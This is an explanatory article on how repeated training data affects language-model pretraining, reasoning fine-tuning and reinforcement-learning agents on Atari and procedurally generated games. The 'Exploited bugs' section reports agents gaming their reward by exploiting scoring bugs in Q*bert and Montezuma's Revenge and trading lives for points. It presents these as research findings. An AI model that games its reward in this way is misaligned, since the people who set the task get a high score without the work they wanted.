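The first term is the unpredictability of language, the second is the cost of a small model, and the third is the cost of too little training. Repetition lowers the third term but raises the fourth, whose strength depends on the constant $P$. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives the best number of epochs:

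$$R_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The best number of epochs is finite whenever $P$ is positive. It rises with the amount of text and falls with the size of the model. If $\beta$ is 0.3, a model ten times smaller can be trained for about six times as many useful passes. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%, which would multiply the best number of epochs by about 2.5 if nothing else changed. But the higher weight decay raised the loss when models saw the text only once.

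The new law was tested by training models with the settings it gave. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. A version of the new law with more constants gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and this second model had the lower validation loss.

These runs lasted at most 16 epochs, so they show the direction in which repetition pushes a model but can't establish what it converges to. Extrapolated beyond the runs, the formula predicts that loss keeps growing forever with the number of epochs, as held-out loss can for a linear classifier.

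The best number of epochs also depends on details that have little to do with the text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on one billion tokens and recorded when validation loss was lowest.

| Training method | Best epoch, 153 million parameters | Best epoch, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Large mini-batches | 40 | 8 |
| Tuned, smaller mini-batches | 112 | 20 |
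| Smaller mini-batches and a recipe adapted to repetition | 240 | 32 |

In each row, the smaller model could use five to seven and a half times as many epochs, close to the estimate from Lovelace and colleagues' formula. According to Min, smaller mini-batches help because their noisier gradients make overfitting harder. The adapted recipe also cuts the documents into new training sequences at every epoch, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same sequence twice. With large mini-batches and the same billion tokens, keeping the sequences and their order fixed gave a best loss of 3.205, shuffling the order gave 3.124, and cutting new sequences gave 3.064.

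Even the longest useful run in the table had a best epoch, but a real training run might never reach that point. For a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, Min extrapolated a best epoch of about 214, which would take 22.6 years to reach on 6,144 graphics processors. Min calls the estimate illustrative, since it lies far outside the range of the experiments.

In another follow-up, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that strong weight decay helps, then added a second loss in which random input tokens are hidden. Their simplified mathematical model suggests that overfitted models learn details that identify a particular passage, because ordinary training can lower its loss by relying on those details, much as a lookup table does. Hiding tokens makes the details unreliable. Adding the second loss lowered validation loss at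 every model size and with every random seed they tried, but only by about 0.03 in the largest models.

Developers repeat training text a limited number of times. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the makers of OLMo-3, an open language model, capped repetition at four to seven passes, and that Microsoft's Phi-4 improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

### Repeating worked solutions

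*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on worked solutions in which a stronger model reasons at length before answering. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

Every run in the main comparison made 51,200 updates, each on one solution. One run used 51,200 different solutions once each, another used 25,600 twice, and so on down to 400 solutions used 128 times. Each run started from the pretrained model. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, which should have favoured the run without repetition.

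They then tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Its last column is the share of tokens in the training solutions that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly, which measures how much of the text it had memorised.

| Passes | Solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens right (Olmo3-7B) |
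|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

All three models improved with repetition until they had memorised nearly all of their training text. After that, Olmo3-7B stayed level through the rest of the table. Qwen3-8B fell from 37.6% to 30.4%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% to 12.4%, which is not far above its score after a single pass. Most of this decline came after 32 passes.

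Each row of the table has half as many solutions as the row above, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of longer training on one dataset. The Qwen models may have declined because of too much repetition, too few examples, or both. A separate experiment with mathematics solutions, again on Olmo3-7B, allows comparisons on a fixed dataset. Going from 4 to 16 passes over 1,600 solutions raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%, and going from 8 to 32 passes over 800 solutions raised it from 25.4% to 30.1%. However, 32 passes are too few to show what unlimited training would do.

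Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with different data and a larger model, Qwen3-14B. After 640 updates, eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 48.0% for one pass over about 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, in mini-batches eight times as large, gave 66.0%, so more examples still helped when they were repeated. Doubling the training to 16 passes was mostly harmless with the usual falling learning rate, but scores dropped on most tests when the rate was high and constant.

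Repetition does not always help. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compared 64 passes over 6,000 examples of shortened reasoning with a single pass over the same examples. Repetition helped when the solutions merged several steps into one, but hurt when they left the reasoning implicit.

### How loss and accuracy can disagree

The repeatedly fine-tuned models had overfitted badly by the standard of the pretraining experiment. As the number of passes grew, Olmo3-7B's loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially, but its benchmark scores improved.

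The two measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the exact wording of the held-out solution, while the benchmarks check only the final answer. Suppose a held-out solution uses "Therefore" where "So" would work just as well. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.95 for "So" and 0.05 for "Therefore", the loss rises to 3.0, even though the model can still write "So" and reach the right answer.

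Greater confidence might even help in a long solution. If every token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ruining the reasoning, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token solutions would avoid this. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, 78% would. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B's predictions became more confident with repetition, but they didn't test whether this caused the better scores.

Milder versions of the same split appear in other training runs. In Kim and colleagues' pretraining runs, benchmark scores began to worsen after about twice as many epochs as validation loss took to begin rising. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs in which a stopping rule based on validation loss would have ended training after about two epochs, although the judged quality of the answers held steady or rose through eight. Soudry and colleagues' image classifier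 had behaved similarly.

The two main experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. But a factor of two in the number of epochs can't explain why fine-tuning still benefits after 16 or 32 passes.

### Learning to finish

Much of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning is good. Across the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32 passes.

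On GPQA, the numbers allow a closer look.

| Passes | Answers finished | Finished answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 62% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 99% | 40.6% |

Accuracy among the finished answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain on this test came from the model finishing more answers. Its reasoning may still have improved, because the questions it finished after one pass may have been the easier ones. If so, keeping 40% accuracy on almost the whole set would be an improvement.

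It is odd that repetition was needed for this. Every run made 51,200 updates on complete solutions, none longer than 10,000 tokens, so the difference can't come from seeing more endings. Ren and colleagues found that their models wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive paths early in fine-tuning, but later gave shorter and more accurate answers. A single pass over varied solutions may leave a model in the early phase, while repetition may bring it to the later one in the same number of updates. Neither group has shown why repetition would be faster.

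### What pretraining had already supplied

The solutions didn't need to be right. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues divided one model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on each group separately. After 16 passes over 400 solutions, the results were:

| Test | Trained on incorrect solutions | Trained on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 37.3% |
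| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| GPQA | 29.3% | 23.4% |

The incorrect solutions may come from harder problems, and that difficulty could make up for the wrong answers. Either way, the model can't have improved by memorizing correct answers.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Several of Ren and colleagues' results support this. They trained Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, and its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. The solutions demonstrated how to check a result and go back after a mistake, but the game can't have taught the model much competition mathematics. Weaker models trained on the same data gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions. The form of the reasoning still matters, since training on a set of low-quality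 solutions left Qwen3-14B at 74.8%, below its original score.

Whether the model was pretrained explains the difference between the two main experiments better than the choice of measure does. A model trained from scratch has to get all its knowledge of language from the 200 million tokens, and memorising them is a poor substitute for more text. A pretrained model can memorise 400 solutions and still solve new problems, because its general ability came from pretraining. The same question of where the ability comes from arises when researchers apply reinforcement learning to a single maths problem.

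Kopiczko and colleagues showed only that, at a fixed number of updates, repeating data beat using new data in three models. This held for both correct and incorrect solutions, and for solutions from both a strong and a weak teacher. The gains ended around the point where the models had fully memorised the training text. The paper does not show that memorisation causes the improvement, and it presents the cause as an open problem.

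### A cost that the test scores missed

Models that score equally after fine-tuning can behave very differently when trained further. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions. The pretrained model could already solve 94.7% of the held-out problems when a prompt made it reason first, but without that prompt it reasoned first in only 39% of its answers. The training was therefore meant to change how often the model reasoned, and did not need to teach it any mathematics.

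Sheikh trained one copy on 579 solutions about eight times each, another on 4,480 solutions once each, and a third on the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a new solution almost every time. After the same number of updates, all three solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each copy for one more epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

| First stage of training | Accuracy after first stage | Accuracy after further training |
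|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% |

Only the copy trained repeatedly on the same texts lost accuracy. The third copy was trained on just as few problems, so the repeated wording caused the damage. The effect recurred in other models and in repeat runs. Its size varied almost fivefold under a harsher second stage, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted it.

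The loss of accuracy also depended on how the later training was done. Sheikh had trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and the second stage kept training the same one. Repetition had made the adapter's weights larger, so later updates changed the model more. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the repeated-text copy lost no accuracy in the extra epoch, but it still lost some in the harsher stage.

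The model had not forgotten how to reason. Five updates on worked solutions brought back nearly all of the lost accuracy.

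## Atari games that always play out the same way

An agent in reinforcement learning influences which situations it trains on, so even unlimited training may leave parts of its environment unexplored. Mathematicians have proved what endless training leads to for the simplest agents, which store a separate number for every situation, if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Agents that play Atari games can't meet that condition. On the original Atari test bed, a program that replayed memorised moves could outscore agents that had learned to play.

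### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *Q-learning*, one of the oldest methods in the field, the agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the total reward from taking that action and then playing as well as possible. A reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. After each move, the agent receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and updates one entry:

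$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.8.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the proof checker Lean to verify that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 when there are finitely many states and actions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. Usually this means that their sum is infinite, so the agent can overcome any bad starting values, and the sum of their squares is finite, so random noise averages out.

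The limit doesn't depend on the starting table, for a reason central to the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026). If an agent knew the rules of its environment and could update all its entries at once, each round would shrink the largest difference between matching entries in any two tables to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 rounds would remove at least 99% of that difference.

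The optimal values are unique, but as Zhang notes, several policies can achieve them. If a game has no chance events and always starts the same way, an open-loop policy, which plays a fixed list of actions, can get the same score as one that reacts to the screen. A table that meets the theorem's conditions also has correct values for states away from the best path, but the score from the usual start doesn't measure those values.

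If the agent never reaches a state, the table's entries for that state keep their starting values forever. In linear regression, the part of the weights that no training input covered also kept its starting value. A table also can't apply what the agent learned in one state to another that looks almost identical.

A table for Atari would be impossibly large, because the console's 1,024 bits of memory allow up to $2^{1024}$ states, a number with 309 digits. Agents instead estimate the values with a formula or a neural network. Each update then also changes the estimates for other states, so the theorem for tables no longer applies. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) cites a report of Q-learning diverging on Atari games and adds that existing theory did not fully explain the performance of the most successful algorithms.

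### A console without randomness

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The program receives the screen and the score, and chooses among 18 joystick actions.

The console had no source of random numbers, so game programmers had to store the starting seed of their random-number formula in the cartridge, according to Hausknecht and Stone (2015) in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*. Some games advanced the formula on every frame, including the title screen, so each game played out differently depending on how long the player waited before pressing start. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

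A computer program can press start at the same moment and repeat the same moves every time. The test bed also contained code to guarantee an identical starting state, so in almost all of its games, the same list of actions always produced the same result.

### The Brute

Several of Machado's co-authors had developed an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. The Brute records every action and observation from each game in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action.

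1. From the root, the Brute usually takes the action with the highest value at each point. Occasionally it takes a random action, which may start a new branch.
2. When the game ends, it works backwards to the root. The value of each action becomes the reward that followed plus the highest value at the next point.
3. Actions that it has never tried count as minus infinity, so the value at the root is the best total score found so far.
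4. The next game follows the best list again. Random actions become rarer at points the Brute has visited often, so it makes most of its changes further along a promising path.

For example, suppose the first game scores 200 points, and in the second a random action at move 50 leads to a score of 350. The Brute then repeats the second game's moves and tries to improve on them. It needs to try each continuation only once, because the same moves always produce the same result.

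The Brute is in effect a table-based learner that treats each whole history as a separate state. Given unlimited time, it would find the best possible list of actions. But agents in these experiments could act up to 3,600 times per game, which allows about $10^{4519}$ different lists, so no run could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Even so, a 2015 paper reported that the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

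### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a test that would penalise memorised lists without making the games harder for agents that react to the screen. They proposed *sticky actions*. On each frame, the game ignores the agent's chosen action $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

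They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25, so a new action starts on time in 75% of cases. The average delay is about a third of a frame, or six milliseconds.

Repeating an action affects a memorised list only if the next action is different, so a list with $k$ changes of action runs exactly as intended with probability $0.75^k$. This is 24% for five changes, 5.6% for ten and 0.3% for 20.

Suppose a list with 20 changes scores 1,000 points when its timing is exact and 100 otherwise, while a policy that reacts to the screen always scores 900. Without sticky actions, the list scores higher. With them, it averages about 103. Randomness can therefore make the reactive policy better when the two would otherwise tie or the list would have a small advantage.

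A shot fired one frame late may still hit, so a list of actions can go slightly wrong and still earn part of its original score.

### Five games, with and without randomness

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa. DQN is a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values from the screen. Their version of Sarsa estimates values with a linear formula based on hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, more than nine days of continuous play. The table shows the average score over the last 100 games of training, averaged over 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

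| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the best score on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its score fell 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell 11% on Asterix and rose slightly on Space Invaders.

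The Brute did badly on the other three games even when nothing was random. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. DQN made about 32 crossings per game and the Brute made about one, probably because an agent that has learned to cross the road can reuse the skill, while the Brute has to discover the moves for each crossing separately. A list of moves that matches DQN's score must exist, since replaying DQN's own moves would give the same score, but the Brute did not come close to finding one.

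### Do ordinary learners memorise?

The Brute's designers built it to exploit determinism, so its scores show that a list of actions can do well, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Hausknecht and Stone provide better evidence on that question. They took two sets of neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered networks and kept the ones with the best scores. One set had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the other on the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step.

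They then tested both sets on 61 games with three kinds of randomness:

- Starting each game with up to 499 steps of doing nothing changed the first set's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But this also hurt the second set considerably.
- Random actions drastically lowered the first set's scores, even at a rate of 0.5%.
- Randomly repeating the previous action was about as damaging to the first set, but had very little effect on the second. Sticky actions work in the same way.

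The agents trained without randomness scored higher on the deterministic games, but their scores were more fragile than those of the agents trained with randomness. Both sets were trained with the same method, and nobody had designed the first to memorise.

The evidence is limited, since the two-page paper reports only combined scores, from a single evaluation of the 61 games for each setting. Fragility also doesn't prove that a network ignores the screen, because the network may respond to it in ways that work only along the one path it encountered during training.

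Sticky actions barely affect DQN's scores. This is evidence on the other side, but it is easy to overstate because Machado and colleagues trained new agents with sticky actions instead of testing the old ones with them. Their comparison shows that DQN can learn to play nearly as well when the game is unpredictable, but not that a network trained on the deterministic games would have coped with delays.

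DQN's training also included randomness throughout. After an initial period with more exploration, the agent took a random action 1% of the time, or about 36 times in a full-length game. A fixed list of actions would have gone wrong here too, so training favored reacting to the screen even when the game was deterministic. This fits the result from the evolved networks, where a random-action rate of 0.5% was enough to make the difference.

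### Exploited bugs

Randomness can penalise an agent for replaying a fixed list of actions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent plays the game as its designers intended. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a network on Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. Their method plays a game with each of 798 slightly altered copies of a network, combines the 50 best and repeats.

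One resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game made the cubes blink and gave the agent close to a million points instead of moving on to the next level. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of this bug.

The best run's average score rose from 8,000 after one hour of training to 263,242 after five hours. But the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. With longer training, the network had learned a solution that earned far more points than ordinary play but worked only under particular conditions.

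Another agent found a trick that depended less on exact timing. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. Sticky actions should do less harm to this policy, because the agent can respond to the enemy's position. They can help distinguish a fixed list of actions from a skill, but they can't show whether the skill is one the game's designers intended.

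Errors in the test bed can also change which policy is best. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that turned a score above one million into a reward of minus one million. An agent that maximised its total reward exactly would have learned to stop scoring just below a million. The researchers fixed the bug before training agents that scored far above a million. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports similar errors in Video Pinball and Defender that can make a stronger agent appear weaker.

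Another agent in *First return, then explore* learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty. It often reached the end of the level on its last life, and a second bug then prevented it from continuing. A bug in an environment is like a wrong label in a dataset, which a model also learns if it fits the data exactly.

### How the tests changed

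The Brute got its high scores on a version of the test bed that researchers have since replaced. Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to a new version and recommended them for both training and testing. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made them the default in *Dopamine*, Google's software for this kind of research. The published settings for DQN and three of its best-known successors had not included them. In the games that Castro and colleagues plotted, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, one of the successors, still beat DQN. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for agents that don't memorise.

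Machado and colleagues also trained DQN and Sarsa with sticky actions for 200 million frames on 60 games. Between 100 million and 200 million frames, scores improved by a statistically significant amount in only 18 games for DQN and 22 for Sarsa, although small changes in DQN were hard to detect with five runs per game. Sarsa's average score on Centipede fell from about 15,600 to 1,189 over the same period. The guarantee for tabular methods doesn't carry over to these agents, since longer training can make a good policy much worse.

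Before sticky actions, a common safeguard was to begin each game with a random number of do-nothing steps. In some games this had little effect. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested 12 saved networks on Q\*bert with up to 30 such steps, and nine of them got the same score in all 30 test games. Even when the starts differ, the rest of the game is deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. With 31 possible starts, an agent could in principle memorise 31 lists of actions, just as an agent trained on a fixed set of levels could memorise one for each level.

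## Agents trained on a fixed set of game levels

An agent that always plays the same Atari game from the same start can score well without learning anything it could use elsewhere. To find out what an agent has learned, researchers train it on some levels of a game and test it on others. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2020, mostly to see how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle new ones. They usually kept the length of training fixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about unlimited training on the same levels.

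### How many levels are enough?

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door without getting killed. Each agent trained for 60 million steps, where a step is one action in the game, not one network update. The table shows average scores, in bold for levels the agent trained on. The maximum score is 10 on level 3 and 8 on the other numbered levels.

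| Test level | Random play | Trained on level 0 | Trained on level 4 | Trained on levels 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.26 | **6.97** | −0.51 | **6.95** |
| Level 1 | 0.17 | −0.45 | 0.99 | **7.17** |
| Level 2 | −0.11 | −0.53 | 0.04 | **7.20** |
| Level 3 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.35 | **8.17** |
| Level 4 | 0.18 | −0.58 | **5.93** | 1.91 |
| Generated, medium | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.98 |
| Generated, hard | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 2.37 |

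The agents trained on a single level scored below random play in seven of their twelve tests on new levels. Training on four levels helped, but the agents still scored far lower on new levels than on the levels they had trained on.

Four levels are very few, so Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a game, CoinRun, that can generate any number of levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels it trained on. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a deeper one.

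| Training levels | Small, training | Small, new levels | Deeper, training | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and slightly even with 16,000. The deeper network had almost no gap by then.

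These comparisons change both the number of levels and how many times an agent plays each one. The agents with unlimited levels played about two million of them. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. Playing each of the 16,000 levels 20,000 times would take roughly 41 billion steps, and nobody knows whether the agent would then start to overfit.

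When trained on unlimited levels, the deeper network solves about 98% of levels it has never seen. When trained on 100 levels, it solves 99.4% of those levels, but its success rate on new levels is more than 30 percentage points lower. The table therefore suggests that overfitting could improve its training performance by about one percentage point.

The number of levels agents need in order to generalize depends on the game. On randomly generated mazes, Cobbe and colleagues still found a gap of more than five points between training and new levels when agents trained on 32,000 levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained for two billion steps on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels, while agents trained for the same number of steps on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both. The agents with unlimited levels were still improving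 at that point, and their scores leveled off at around 20 after about six billion steps.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, training scores also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers attribute this to large sets including easier levels that teach skills useful on harder ones. If so, an agent trained on few levels may fall short of the best score even on those levels.

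They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. This resembles a deterministic Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was random they did so badly that they seemed to have learned almost no general skills.

### Longer training on the same levels

A few experiments followed agents long enough to show how their performance on new levels changes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze game using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely in small, limited steps. The agents' score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy they started with.

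Zhang and colleagues, who also trained the Acrobot agents, saw the same order of events in a simulated task where the agent had to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. With a single training seed, the agent first learned a simple policy that helped slightly on new seeds, then overfitted and did worse on them. About five seeds had been enough when there was only one box, but with five boxes the agents still overfitted with 100 seeds.

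A constant supply of new levels doesn't remove the problem if they all come from the same generator. Justesen and colleagues trained some Zelda agents on a new hard level in every episode. Between 60 and 100 million steps, their score on such levels rose from 3.56 to 4.38, but their average score on the five hand-designed levels fell from 1.50 to 1.39. When the difficulty adapted to the agent's success, that average rose from 2.26 to 2.41.

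In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of several Procgen games and compared their scores with random play on the same levels. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, agents completed 44% of their training levels after 8 million steps and 69% after 25 million. Their completion rate on new levels rose only from 29% to 30%, while random play completed about 32%. But in StarPilot, a shooting game, scores on new levels rose from about 18 to 28.

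Keshari's longer runs also used 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 16, which meant fewer but larger rounds of updates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer training. Still, the two games differed enough that training for more steps probably doesn't have one general effect. In the mazes that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues studied in 2018, many agents' test scores stayed level. None of these papers reports a late jump like the one in modular arithmetic, but the runs are too short to rule one out.

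### The zookeeper's map

Ghosh and colleagues use the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters to explain why the best policy for the training levels may be a poor one for new levels. The robot can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough training, it can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. But maps of new zoos look different, and it will misread some of them.

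Suppose the robot reads 70% of new maps correctly.

| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Always read the map | 100% | 70% |
| Always look through the windows | 95% | 95% |
| Read familiar maps, otherwise look | 100% | 95% |

In training, always reading the map beats always looking through the windows by five percentage points. A better optimiser will find the map-reading strategy more reliably, which makes the robot perform worse in new zoos. The third strategy ties with map reading in training and would do much better in new zoos, but training doesn't favour it over map reading because every training map is familiar.

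Training in more zoos would make the robot better at reading new maps, a skill that more training steps can't improve. Once the robot read more than 95% of new maps correctly, map reading would be the better strategy everywhere.

### Acting without knowing which environment this is

The map shows the zookeeper robot everything it needs, including the otters' location, but the robot doesn't know how to read every map, so in practice the location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge.

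Let $D$ be everything that the training levels reveal, and let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability that $M$ is the true environment, given $D$. At the start of each episode, chance picks one environment $M$ according to these probabilities, and it stays the same until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$, the ordinary state within $M$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

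$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in environment $M$. If the probabilities correctly describe what the training levels leave uncertain, this value equals the policy's expected return at test time. Ordinary training maximises the return in the training levels instead, as if they settled what the environment is.

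How bad can the result be? In Ghosh and colleagues' proof, there are two possible environments and two actions. Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 in environment A and loses $c$ in environment B. Say that the training evidence leaves a 1% chance of B, and that $c$ is 199. A policy that always switches is optimal with 99% probability, but its average reward per step is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$$

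Acting at random averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0. Raising $c$ makes the switching policy arbitrarily bad. More training in A wouldn't help, because switching is the best policy there.

The best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are best in none of the candidate environments. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely, and an agent can stay or switch in one of two ways. Compared with staying, one switch earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, and the other loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. An agent without memory should always stay, even though each environment has a switch that would be better.

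These proofs show that something can happen but don't establish how often. The first proof depends on a rare and very large loss that never appeared in training. An agent can lose at most one coin in a CoinRun level, so the damage there is limited. The probabilities also depend on assumptions made before training about new levels, and nobody can calculate them for a realistic game.

### Repeating the same wrong guess

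Ghosh and colleagues then built a task in which the failure is easy to see. The agent looks at a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A right answer ends the episode. The agent loses one point for a wrong answer and has to guess again about the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

The agent had learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. If its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out. Two modified versions did better. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order of likelihood without repeating any. All three versions had the same training score because they knew every training picture and got each one right on the first guess.

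Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. On average, repeating the wrong answer then loses 2 points per picture, guessing randomly after a mistake loses about 0.88, and trying each remaining category once loses at most 0.5, even if the order is no better than chance. All three policies score the same in training, so training longer won't reliably produce the best one.

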